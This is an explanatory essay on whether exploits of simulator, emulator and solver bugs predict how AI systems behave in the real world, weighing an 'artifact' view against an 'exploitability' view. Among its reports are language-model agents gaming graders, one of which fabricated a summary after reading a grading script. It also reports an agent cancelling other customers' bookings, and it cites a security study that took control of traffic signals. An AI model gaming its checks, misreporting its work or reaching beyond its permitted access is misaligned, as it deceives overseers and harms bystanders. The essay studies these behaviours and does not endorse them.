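# Whether simulator-bug exploits bear on AI acting in the real world

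## What a simulator exploit is and what is in dispute

A simulator exploit is a high-scoring behavior that works only because a simulator, an emulator or a numerical solver does not behave as its designers assumed. Engineers train many learning programs in these environments before using them elsewhere, and some of the programs have scored well by relying on errors in the environment instead of doing the task. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about what it implies for AI systems that act outside simulation, among physical machines, live computer networks and people.

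In 2019, the programmer Code Bullet tried to train a simulated two-legged figure, built from a few blocks, to walk. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports that the figure instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. An entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, attributes the sliding to a quirk in Box2D, a two-dimensional physics simulator. One leg clipped into the other, which solid legs cannot do, and "phantom forces" moved the figure along.

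### Improving behavior against a score

For a simulated figure to learn to walk, its designer supplies a body, a simulated world and a score, such as the distance covered. A search procedure then looks for movements that raise the score, so nobody programs the steps. Nearly all the disputed cases come from reinforcement learning or evolutionary search.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. If one attempt yields the rewards r₁, r₂, … , r_T, training searches for the policy with the highest expected value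 of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. It does this by trial and error, making actions that led to high totals more likely. For an agent learning to walk, the reward at each instant might be the distance covered since the previous instant, so the total is the distance traveled.

Evolutionary search scores each candidate in a population with a fitness function, copies the best scorers with small random changes, and repeats the cycle over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is how far it walks before it falls, and the controllers that take it farthest become the parents of the next generation. The public list includes Code Bullet's walker among evolved creatures of this kind.

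Under either procedure, the designer can convey what they want to the search only through the score and the simulated world. A score that adds up distances is the same whether the figure walks or slides. Suppose that one random variation presses a leg slightly into its neighbor and the figure gains a few centimeters. The procedure keeps that variation and builds on it, and no part of the process has to represent that the gain came from a bug. In this way, as Lehman and colleagues put it, evolution can amplify even minor flaws in simulated physics. The word "optimizer" covers both procedures and any other that searches for higher scores.

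### What the simulated world approximates

Designers accept imperfect simulators because simulation usually runs much faster than real time, which allows far more attempts than a physical robot could make. The speed comes from shortcuts, which differ between kinds of software.

A numerical solver computes approximate answers to equations that describe continuous change, usually by cutting time into short steps. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, treats velocity as constant during a step of length h, so the new position equals the old position plus h times the velocity. It updates velocity from acceleration in the same way. The error grows as things move faster. When a weight bounces on a frictionless spring with angular frequency ω (how rapidly it oscillates), each Euler step multiplies its energy by 1 + (hω)², although its real energy is constant. If the weight oscillates ten times faster,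 the fraction of false energy added at each step is a hundred times larger. Lehman and colleagues report that swimming creatures evolved by the researcher Karl Sims in the 1990s exploited integration errors of this kind by twitching small body parts quickly, which let them swim at unrealistic speeds.

A physics engine, such as Box2D, combines a solver with rules for how joints hold bodies together, when bodies collide and what forces result. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with robot hands, lists features of real contact that most engines simplify to keep computation manageable, including multiple simultaneous contacts, the deformation of soft materials and varying friction. Engines also tend to simplify motors or omit parts of their behavior.

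Contact is the part that matters for the walker. Real solids stop at each other's surfaces. An engine that checks positions only at discrete moments can find that two bodies already overlap, and it then has to push them apart. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a severe case in PhysX, another physics engine. Between one step and the next, a can ended up inside the wall of a basket, and its speed rose from 0.2 to 22 meters per second within a single step while no part of the robot touched it. In failures of this type, the robot had placed the object correctly and the simulator threw it out, so the error turned a success into a failure. The walker benefited from what looks like a similar error. Such a flaw becomes an exploit only when it raises the score and the search finds it, so an engine can contain many that no policy ever exploits.

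An emulator imitates a particular machine, such as an old game console, closely enough to run its original programs on a modern computer. It approximates the machine's hardware, including the processor's timing, the memory layout and the graphics chip's behavior. Unlike an error in the emulator, a bug in the game itself also appears on the original console, so behavior that relies on it is not, strictly speaking, an exploit of the emulator, though people often tell the two kinds of story together.

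### Specification gaming, reward hacking and vulnerabilities

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the public list, applies the term to both reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms, but only to clear hacks, not to mediocre solutions. The walker is an example because it moved along without walking.

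Much specification gaming, however, needs no fault in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A physical arm could do the same with a physical block and collect the same undeserved reward, so the case is evidence about how the designers wrote the objective, not about the quality of the simulated physics. Simulator exploits are the narrower category of cases in which the trick depends on the simulated world behaving differently from how its builders thought it would.

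Reward hacking is specification gaming in which an AI earns reward, or a passing score, in an unintended way, though Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some authors use "reward hacking" only for exploits during reinforcement learning, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation function, even after training. The difference matters when people compare the walker, which learned its exploit while training in the simulator it exploited, with a finished product that games a test it has never seen.

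In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent. The overlapping legs in Box2D do not obviously count as one, because the engine's developers were trying to produce plausible motion, not to keep intruders out. Much of the disagreement is about whether a modeling error and a security hole are alike in the ways that matter.

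The AI systems most often at issue today are language-model agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. They differ from the walker in prior information as well as scale. The walker's search began with no information about Box2D and could find its quirks only by chance, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about software, including how it fails, and may recognize a weak point before trying anything.

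### Two readings of the walker

On the artifact view, simulator exploits result from poor simulation and are little evidence of how AI behaves in the real world. On the exploitability view, they model how capable agents will use flaws in real systems. Proponents of the artifact view can say that correcting the collision code solves the problem, but proponents of the exploitability view will reply that this removes one flaw without changing the process that found it.

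Few authors defend the artifact view in its pure form, but Rudner and Toner (2021) come close in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. They hold that a simulated robot exploiting a simulator bug is among the simplest kinds of specification problem, that such problems usually become obvious well before deployment, and that they concern engineers more than high-level decision-makers. But this is a judgment about priorities, since they worry more about subtle misspecifications that pass every test and do harm slowly, and they expect specification problems to grow as machine learning moves into more complex settings. Krakovna and colleagues grant that the walker may at first seem irrelevant to a world without simulator bugs, but answer that the underlying problem is a "failure of abstraction", an argument that needs more space than a definition allows. Dharna and colleagues offer the broadest recent version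 of the exploitability view, that anything that can influence the objective, including wiring, ambient signals and people, can become part of what an optimizer exploits.

The disagreement is hard to settle partly because it runs together three separate questions:

- Would the same exploit work outside the simulator?
- Do real systems have flaws of their own?
- Would an agent find those flaws and use them?

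The answer to the question about transfer can be "no" even if the answer to both of the others is "yes". The exploitability view requires that real systems contain usable flaws and that agents will use them. It does not require that the walker's slide work on real pavement. Showing that a particular trick fails on hardware therefore supports the artifact view less than it may seem to.

### Which evidence bears on which question

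The walker's exploit could not transfer to a physical robot, because solid legs do not pass through each other. In general, finding out whether an exploit transfers requires experiments on physical machines. Roboticists call the difference between a behavior's performance in simulation and on hardware the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, warns that a policy may perform very well in simulation just by exploiting inaccuracies in the model, and that moving such a policy to a real robot can endanger the robot and anyone near it. An exploit that fails to transfer can therefore still do damage by causing the robot to malfunction.

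A failure on hardware does not by itself prove that a policy was exploiting the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length overview, explains that a small early mismatch puts the robot in a situation its training did not cover, which makes its next action worse, and the errors compound. To isolate faulty physics, it recommends sending identical command sequences to the simulated and real robots and comparing their responses. For the walker, this test would show at once that the responses diverge when the real legs touch and stop.

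The same question arises for simulators that are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what happens next. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports that policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside such networks, but in all 80 episodes in physics. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks could not learn what a fall looks like, and training led the policies into the region where the networks' errors favored them. This is strong evidence that exploits of this type do not carry over. It does not show whether the real world has exploitable weaknesses of a different sort.

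Evidence about how many exploitable flaws the real world contains has to come from outside simulators. The laws of motion contain no bugs for a walking robot to exploit, but a deployed AI system also deals with software, sensors, institutions and people. The relevant evidence is counts of vulnerabilities in working software, experiments in which researchers fool real sensors, and the record of people finding loopholes in rules. Simulator cases add very little, because the number of errors in a two-dimensional physics engine is no guide to the number in a bank's payment system, whose owners employ people to find and fix them.

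Whether an agent would find and use such flaws depends on both its ability and its inclination. On ability, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific assessment, notes that in 2025 an AI agent finished ahead of at least 95% of the teams in a large hacking contest. But entrants in such a contest are told to attack or defend systems, so the result shows what an agent can do when asked and leaves open whether an agent given a different task would resort to hacking.

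Controlled experiments test inclination more directly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a language model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. Every frontier model they tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was asked to summarize a set of articles. It found one of the files empty, read the grading script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also finds specification gaming in models that had no training on the task at hand, unlike a walker shaped by many attempts in one simulator. These experiments mostly test whether a model will take an unearned score that is easy to get. Breaking into a protected system takes longer and is harder. The closest evidence on that comes from incidents,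 above all the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Case reports from simulators bear on discovery and use. They show that an optimizer can find flaws nobody knew about, and that this requires no intention to cheat, but they can't show how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, which left out the thousands of uneventful training runs that produced an ordinary walk. The walker's search could also fail any number of times with almost no consequences, and nobody was watching for attempts to exploit the simulator. Real systems seldom offer these conditions.

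## Reported exploits of physics engines, emulators and numerical solvers

Many published reports of simulator exploits describe the faulty code in enough detail to explain why the exploit worked. A large share of them come from Lehman and colleagues, who published 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers. They called the cases that depend on bugs "unintended debugging" because each one exposed a fault the researchers had not known about. Some of these faults are in the simulated physics, and others are in code unrelated to physics.

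### Energy gained from the time step

Karl Sims built his virtual creatures from connected blocks and evolved their bodies together with the small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. His twitching swimmers exploited false energy that came from Euler's method. A short calculation shows why this worked for fast movements but not slow ones.

Take the weight on a frictionless spring again, with mass 1, position x and velocity v. Its acceleration is −ω²x and its energy is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². One Euler step of length h gives:

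new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

Putting these values into the energy formula produces two cross terms, +hω²xv and −hω²xv, which cancel. What remains is the growth factor given earlier:

new E = (1 + (hω)²) × E

Because the extra term is a square, it is never negative, so the errors of successive steps add up instead of averaging out. If hω is 0.1, each step adds 1% to the energy, and 100 steps multiply it by about 2.7 (1.01¹⁰⁰). The same number of steps adds only about 1% if hω is 0.01, but multiplies the energy by roughly 5,500 if hω is 0.3. Over one full oscillation, the energy grows by about 87% when hω is 0.1 and about 6.5% when it is 0.01.

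False energy helps a swimmer only if it exceeds what drag from the water removes. If drag adds an acceleration of −γv, each step of length h multiplies the square of the oscillation's size by 1 − hγ + (hω)², where ω is the angular frequency. The motion therefore grows when hω² is greater than γ and dies away when it is less. With a step of 0.01 seconds and a γ of 1 per second, oscillations faster than about 1.6 per second (ω = 10) gain energy, while slower ones lose it, as they should.

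These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation simplifies a limb driven by its own joints to a weight on a spring. But it explains why selection for speed favored quick movements and small parts, since light parts can reverse direction more quickly than heavy ones. It also explains how the flaw could go unnoticed, since a designer who tested the simulator with an ordinary swimming stroke would have seen almost nothing wrong.

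Halving the time step halves the false energy gained per simulated second but doubles the computation. A repair that takes less computation is to update the velocity first and then use the new velocity to move the weight. For this oscillator, that stops the steady energy growth as long as hω stays below 2. Lehman and colleagues report that after the exploits in Sims's simulator were patched, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving that did not violate the laws of physics.

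### Collisions and contact

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different fault, in the code that detected and responded to collisions. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air.

Not all of his odd results were simulator exploits. When he rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, some grew tall and rigid and fell over. A tall, rigid body would also fall in the real world, so the flaw was in the scoring. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring its movement.

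In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, simulated soft robots evolved to exploit a rule meant to save computation. The simulator used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, because it estimated them to be less stable. Robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. During that step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected contact and pushed them back out.

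The push added energy to the robot. If the engine pushes like a spring of stiffness k, a cell falling at speed v can sink by up to vh during a time step h, and the push then gives it up to ½k(vh)² of energy. Doubling the time step quadruples this maximum. Springy ground in the real world would have taken that energy from the cell as it sank, but the simulated ground resisted only once the cell was inside it. By repeating the cycle, the robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground. The body design controlled the accuracy of the physics, so selecting for speed also selected for a coarser simulation. To stop this, the researchers increased damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

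Commercial engines have had similar faults. In the 2005 video game NERO, robots evolve while people play, and players can put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and let them climb straight up the walls.

The best-known contact exploits come from the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Two teams of agents trained in the physics engine MuJoCo. At each moment, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in by ramp. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play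 area, far from the shelter.

After a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers found a way around this defense. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. Grabbing the box bound the agent to it, so the force moved both. A person standing on a real crate who pulls it forward by its edge also pushes it backward with their feet, and the two forces cancel.

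The mistake was in the researchers' rule for how agents move, not in MuJoCo. If an outside force acts on an agent that is firmly gripping a box, the box should move, so even a perfect physics engine would have reproduced the exploit. Better simulated physics would not by itself prevent such exploits, because designers also have to specify what the agents can do, and they can get that wrong.

Other glitches in the same game did depend on the engine. According to a summary by the publisher Packt, hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders also took a box and ran away with it endlessly, unless the researchers penalized leaving the play area. Running away required only an area without a boundary, not an error in the physics. OpenAI, where most of the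 team worked, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies the agents found.

The hiders learned to counter box surfing by locking every box before building their shelter, so in this game the exploit led to a defense without any change to the code. The defense was only partial. Baker and colleagues report that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

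### Game code, number limits and memory

Another exploit occurred in Q*bert, a 1980s video game that involves no physics, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s to train neural networks on eight Atari games, including Q*bert. In one solution, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points before the time limit. The previous best score was around 24,000. The on-screen counter, which goes no higher than 99,999, rolled over many times.

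Chrabaszcz and colleagues call the Q*bert fault an in-game bug but write that they do not know what causes it. That leaves some doubt about whether the fault is in the game or in the emulator that ran it. Entering the same joystick movements on an original console could resolve this. If the fault is in the game, the agent found a flaw in a commercial product that people had played for decades. Lehman and colleagues add that even the original developers of Q*bert had not known of it, although they had worked on a different version.

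A simulator can give a terrible solution a perfect score when a number exceeds the largest value it can store. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved controllers produced forces that would have torn a real aircraft apart, but these were so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero. Zero force meant no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, so the controllers scored perfectly.

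In a 1997 class taught by Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could play on extremely distant squares. Evolution favored networks that played on one right away, which won many games because the opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

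Of all the cases in the collection, the tic-tac-toe player comes closest to exploiting a security vulnerability. The opposing programs were working software, not simulations, and any outsider who could choose the coordinates could have crashed them the same way. Security engineers call this denial of service, where an input exhausts a program's resources and stops it from working. The artifact view explains the twitching swimmers well, but it explains little about a case like this, because there was no simulated physics to get wrong.

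### Loopholes in mathematical scoring programs

A recent mathematics project ran into the same kinds of flaws with a much more capable search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores what they produce, and the better programs are the starting point for the next round. The system slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of the problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

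In the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find a function f that maximizes a ratio. The numerator is the smallest value of ∫f(x)f(x+t)dx for t between 0 and 1, which measures how much the function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. The denominator is the square of ∫|f(x)|dx. Earlier work had proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411 and had found a function that reaches about 0.37. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and a scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. They write that the system "always eventually figured out a way to cheat", with highly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores.

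Numerical integration can be exploited this way because it samples a function at a limited number of points and assumes the values in between. In the simplest scheme, the value at each point stands for the whole gap up to the next one, so a spike a thousandth as wide as the gap counts for a thousand times its true area if it sits exactly on a sample point. Such errors raise the ratio when they inflate the numerator more than the denominator. These functions varied too sharply for the grid, and Sims's swimmers benefited from a similar weakness by moving too fast for the time step.

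To prevent this, the authors write that if they tried the problem again, they would let the system submit only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes. Such a function is constant on each interval, so a finite sum gives its integral exactly, and the system can't exploit unchecked values between sample points. They had already used this setup on related problems, where it improved on the previous bounds.

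AlphaEvolve also exploited rounding. When the team asked for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it, the first checker accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the differences between the distances were too small for the checker to detect. Exact arithmetic prevents this but is slower. For one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the team compared a fast but "leaky" checker that rounded its numbers with a more reliable one that used exact fractions.

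The moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor, posed the same difficulty as collision detection. A program that checks the sofa's position only at separate moments would let it pass through a wall between those moments, much as the soft robots' cells sank into the ground. The team therefore gave credit only for the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times. This method cannot reward an impossible sofa, though it can score a good one too low.

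In some problems approximation was harmless because a proof accounted for the remaining error. AlphaEvolve's task was to arrange equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. Once the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, a separate mathematical argument could show that a nearby exact arrangement exists. This raised the largest number of spheres known to be possible from 592 to 593.

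Mathematics is unusually well suited to repairs like these because the problem has an exact definition, and with enough effort programmers can make the scoring program match it. No one has an equally exact definition of how a rubber foot grips a wet floor, so the designer of a physics engine has to use an approximation, which may contain further errors.

### What the cases establish, and why they give no rate

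The reports show that exploits occur, and many also show what caused them. The strongest evidence about causes comes from repairs. If changing the suspected code makes the behavior disappear, as it did in Sims's simulator, that code was probably the cause. The Q*bert report lacks this evidence because nobody identified the faulty code.

Removing one flaw does not always end the exploitation. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search produced an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search found low-energy results that broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. Repair is sometimes enough, since Sims's creatures moved realistically after the patches.

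The collection makes exploits look more common than they are, because Lehman and colleagues compiled it by asking for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution. A researcher whose simulated robots had walked normally for ten years would have had nothing to send in.

Other biases, by contrast, cause exploits to be underreported. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug and never publish what happened. Exploits are also easiest to notice when the results are implausibly good. The Q*bert agent scored about forty times the previous record, AlphaEvolve's functions exceeded a proven maximum, and Feldt's planes landed almost perfectly from the start. An exploit that made a simulated robot 5% faster could be mistaken for ordinary progress.

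The anecdotes are sometimes inconsistent. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe a second Q*bert strategy, in which the agent jumps off the platform so that an enemy follows it to its death. In their paper, the agent loses a life but earns enough points to win a new one, which would be a clever use of the rules. In the later collection, which lists Chrabaszcz and Hutter among its co-authors, a known bug keeps the game from counting the lost life, so only that version describes an exploit of faulty code.

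*Back to Basics* reports enough runs for a rough estimate of how often training found the blinking-platform bug in Q*bert. Its main comparison covers eight games and two algorithms, with three training runs for each combination, or 48 runs in all. Each finished network was tested 30 times, and the network that found the bug scored low in 22 of those tests. If it scored nearly a million points in each of the other eight, its average should be a little under 267,000. One Q*bert run in the comparison averaged 263,242, and no other run in any game came near that figure. Training therefore seems to have found the bug in one of the 48 runs, or one of the six on Q*bert.

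That count is weak evidence of how often exploits occur in other settings. On the first AlphaEvolve problem, the system found a way to cheat every time it could submit arbitrary functions. The frequency depends on the search method, how long it runs, how many usable flaws the environment has, and what the designers allow as a solution. To estimate a general rate, researchers would have to inspect a representative sample of training runs, including those with unremarkable scores.

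## The argument from simulator exploits to real-world risk, and the arguments against it

The case reports don't show how often exploits occur, and almost all of them come from systems nobody depended on. Treating them as evidence about the real world therefore requires a further argument. Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave the best-known argument in 2020. Most objections to it deny one particular step.

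### From a bug to a false assumption

The argument relies on a broad meaning of "task specification". For Krakovna and colleagues, the specification includes the environment in which an agent trains as well as the reward. It then runs as follows:

1. A designer chooses a score with some picture of the environment in mind, and expects that the practical way to score well is to do the task.
2. Part of that picture is false, often because of a detail that never occurred to the designer.
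3. As a result, some behavior scores well without doing the task.
4. A good enough optimizer finds that behavior.
5. Designers of real systems also rely on assumptions they have not examined, so the same thing can happen outside a simulator.

This is what Krakovna and colleagues mean by a failure of abstraction. An abstraction is a simplified description that leaves out details thought not to matter, and it fails when one of them turns out to matter.

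Let M be the system the designer has in mind and S the system the agent acts on. The designer has reason to think that any behavior with a high score in M does the task, but the agent earns its score in S. If S differs from M in a way the agent's actions can expose, a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent did the task. For the sliding walker, S is Box2D and M is a world of solid bodies. For a deployed agent, S is the real world and M is what its designer believes about the real world. Because the mismatch is between a system and the designer's beliefs about it, S can contain an exploit while obeying the laws of physics.

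Krakovna and colleagues give the real-world example of an AI system that optimizes traffic. Its designers might assume that the traffic-routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities, but a sufficiently clever agent could discover one. Krakovna and colleagues do not say what the agent would do with it, but suppose the agent is scored on the average travel time in one district. If the flaw gave it control of signals in the next district, it could hold cars back at the boundary, reducing travel times inside the district while making drivers outside wait longer.

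The optimizer is hypothetical, but for at least one real network the assumption was false. In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Ghena, Beyer and colleagues tested a wireless system in Michigan that controlled just under 100 traffic signals. They found unencrypted communications, default passwords and controllers open to known attacks. With the road agency's cooperation, they changed the lights at a real intersection on command. They attributed the flaws to a general lack of attention to security rather than to any single device, and expected to find similar flaws elsewhere. More than 40 US states used such systems at the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan's Traffic Lights* (2014). Trend Micro's *Single Connected Car Can Trick Smart Traffic Lights Into Causing Intersection Clogging* describes a separate study in which false data from one car made a traffic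 system register congestion that did not exist.

These studies support the second step of the argument but not the fourth. Security researchers found the flaws by deliberately looking for them, and a program meant to shorten journeys might never search for any.

### Five conditions for a real-world exploit

An exploit can do harm outside a simulator only if five conditions hold at once. Simulators easily meet most of them, but real systems vary.

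| Condition | In a simulator | In a real system | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false assumption exists | Almost always, since engines approximate physics on purpose | Not in the laws of motion, but possibly in software, sensors and rules | An audit finds a flaw that the owners did not know about |
| The agent's actions can reach it | Usually, since every action passes through the simulator's code | Depends on the agent's connections and permissions | Engineers trace which systems the agent's commands can affect |
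| Search finds it | Often, with millions of cheap attempts | Attempts are fewer and may be costly, but the agent may know of similar flaws | Testers plant a flaw in a copy of the system and count how often agents find it |
| The objective rewards it | Yes, by definition, or it would not be an exploit | Only if the shortcut raises the score by more than any penalty lowers it | Testers compare the scores of agents that use the flaw and agents that do not |
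| Nobody stops it in time | Researchers often look only after training | Owners, monitoring software or the authorities may step in | Investigators compare the time the agent needs to do harm with the time defenders need to respond |

The second condition is easy to overlook in the traffic example. The Michigan researchers had to get a compatible radio to join the network. An optimizer that set the signal timings would already be connected, because the central server could send commands to any intersection.

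The chance that any one flaw leads to harm is the product of five probabilities, each calculated given that the earlier conditions hold. If each were one half, the product would be about 3%. But a large system can have many flaws. If it had 100 and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one led to harm would be 1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. These numbers are invented, and real outcomes are not independent, because one good defense can block a whole class of exploits. Still, this is how two people can agree that a particular exploit is unlikely and disagree about the overall risk.

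*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes a minor incident in which all five conditions seem to have held. An AI agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The booking system's designers presumably assumed that customers could cancel only their own places. The agent could reach the cancellation function and discovered how to use it on other people's bookings, the new booking counted as success, and nobody intervened before a place came free. The harm was small, and one anecdote doesn't show how often such incidents happen, but no part of this one depended on a simulator.

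### Physical law and the things people build

The artifact view is most convincing about physics, because no real animal or robot can gain energy the way Sims's swimmers did. appliedAI's *Simulation in robotics*, a summary of a research paper, notes that simulators may also change an object's velocity directly or ignore gyroscopic forces, which affect how a spinning body turns.

The errors also vary with the type of collision. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three popular simulators with recordings of real collisions. For a cube tossed onto a table, the simulators reproduced impacts without bounce surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce bounce. For a two-legged robot landing from a jump, they captured the overall motion, but differences between the real robot and its simulated model limited their accuracy. A defender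 of the artifact view can fairly conclude that a physics exploit mainly reveals what the engine's developers chose to approximate.

People on the other side can accept all of this, because a deployed agent also acts through things that people built. A delivery robot cannot avoid friction, but the elevator it calls and the map it follows depend on software. Physics also does not always match designers' expectations. Electronic circuits produced by evolutionary search have relied on physical effects their designer had not planned to use.

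### Repair

A simulator bug is usually easy to fix. The developer changes some code and reruns the training, and nobody gets hurt. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, thinks that AI safety in general will work much like this. Scott Alexander quotes him at length in *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (2026). Decker compares it to aviation, where he says engineers have no grand theory of crashes but "patch little problems", test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs.

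Even in simulators, flaws can remain long after they are discovered. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* finds that objects are still frequently ejected, as the can in the basket was, although this was already a known effect of the type of solver involved. In real systems, repairs also have to be installed on the equipment. In Michigan, the vendor had fixed one of the flaws in newer software, but the signal controllers Ghena and colleagues examined were still running an older version.

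A deeper problem with the comparison to aviation is that an optimizer, unlike metal fatigue, can seek out the flaws that inspectors missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and ordinary use triggers each one once in a million operations. Fixing 99 of them cuts accidental failures by 99%, but an optimizer that finds the last one can use it every time. Repair still helps, because a rare flaw takes longer to find than a common one, but the accident rate no longer measures how much it helps.

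Alexander's own reply is about correcting the agent rather than the environment. AI companies reward models for passing tests, some of which are impossible to pass honestly, and penalize models they catch cheating. He argues that models therefore earn the most reward by cheating without getting caught. This is a prediction about incentives, and it depends on how often developers notice the cheating. If they caught nearly every attempt, honest work would score higher on any test a model could pass honestly.

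In a newer version of the artifact view, the fault lies in the test environment rather than the physics engine. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, attributes the July 2026 intrusion more to poor engineering of the systems around the agents than to the agents themselves. *AIs will be used in "unhinged" configurations* responds to a similar complaint about unrealistic safety tests by arguing that real deployments are often odd too. People use strange prompts, and the software that connects a model to its tools has bugs.

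Krakovna and colleagues agree with the artifact view that specification gaming comes from a badly specified task, not a defect in the learning algorithm. But unlike its proponents, they expect designers to make more false assumptions as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail. Raghavan and Schneier go further and argue that nobody has ever been able to specify human intentions completely. If they are right, better engineering can reduce the number of false assumptions but cannot eliminate them.

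### Attempts and resets

Another objection is that simulators allow far more practice than the real world does. The seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game began box surfing only after 380 million episodes. If each episode had taken one minute on a physical robot, one robot would have needed more than 700 years, and a thousand robots almost nine months, assuming none broke. A real agent also cannot reset the situation after it crashes a car or empties a bank account.

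Even unlimited practice does not guarantee that an AI will find a bug. Sims (1994) wrote that evolving creatures will "inevitably" discover and exploit any bugs in a simulation. That may be a good rule for an engine where exploiting small errors is rewarded right away, but it is too strong in general, since apparently only one of the six Q*bert runs found the blinking-platform bug.

The objection works well against agents that begin with no knowledge and learn by moving physical machines, but it is weaker when the target is software. Anyone with a copy of a program can attack it in private and restart it as often as they like, and a flaw in the copy is also in the original. An agent can also fail many times on a live system, because a server that rejects a bad request usually keeps running. A language model trained on descriptions of a type of flaw may need very few attempts.

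An agent may also be deployed with a habit of cheating that it formed over thousands of attempts in training. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which researchers trained language models in environments with deliberate loopholes. In some environments, the models found an exploit by chance, received a reward and then used it more and more. In others, the scoring favored cheating from the start, and cheating became the dominant approach.

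Whether such a habit carries over to other settings is uncertain. *Nicholas Decker in Hell* grants that a small but growing amount of research seems to find that misbehavior learned on automatically graded tasks does not immediately spread to different kinds of work. This supports the artifact view, though less so for agents whose real job resembles those tasks, such as agents that revise code until it passes a set of tests.

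### Early tests and defenders

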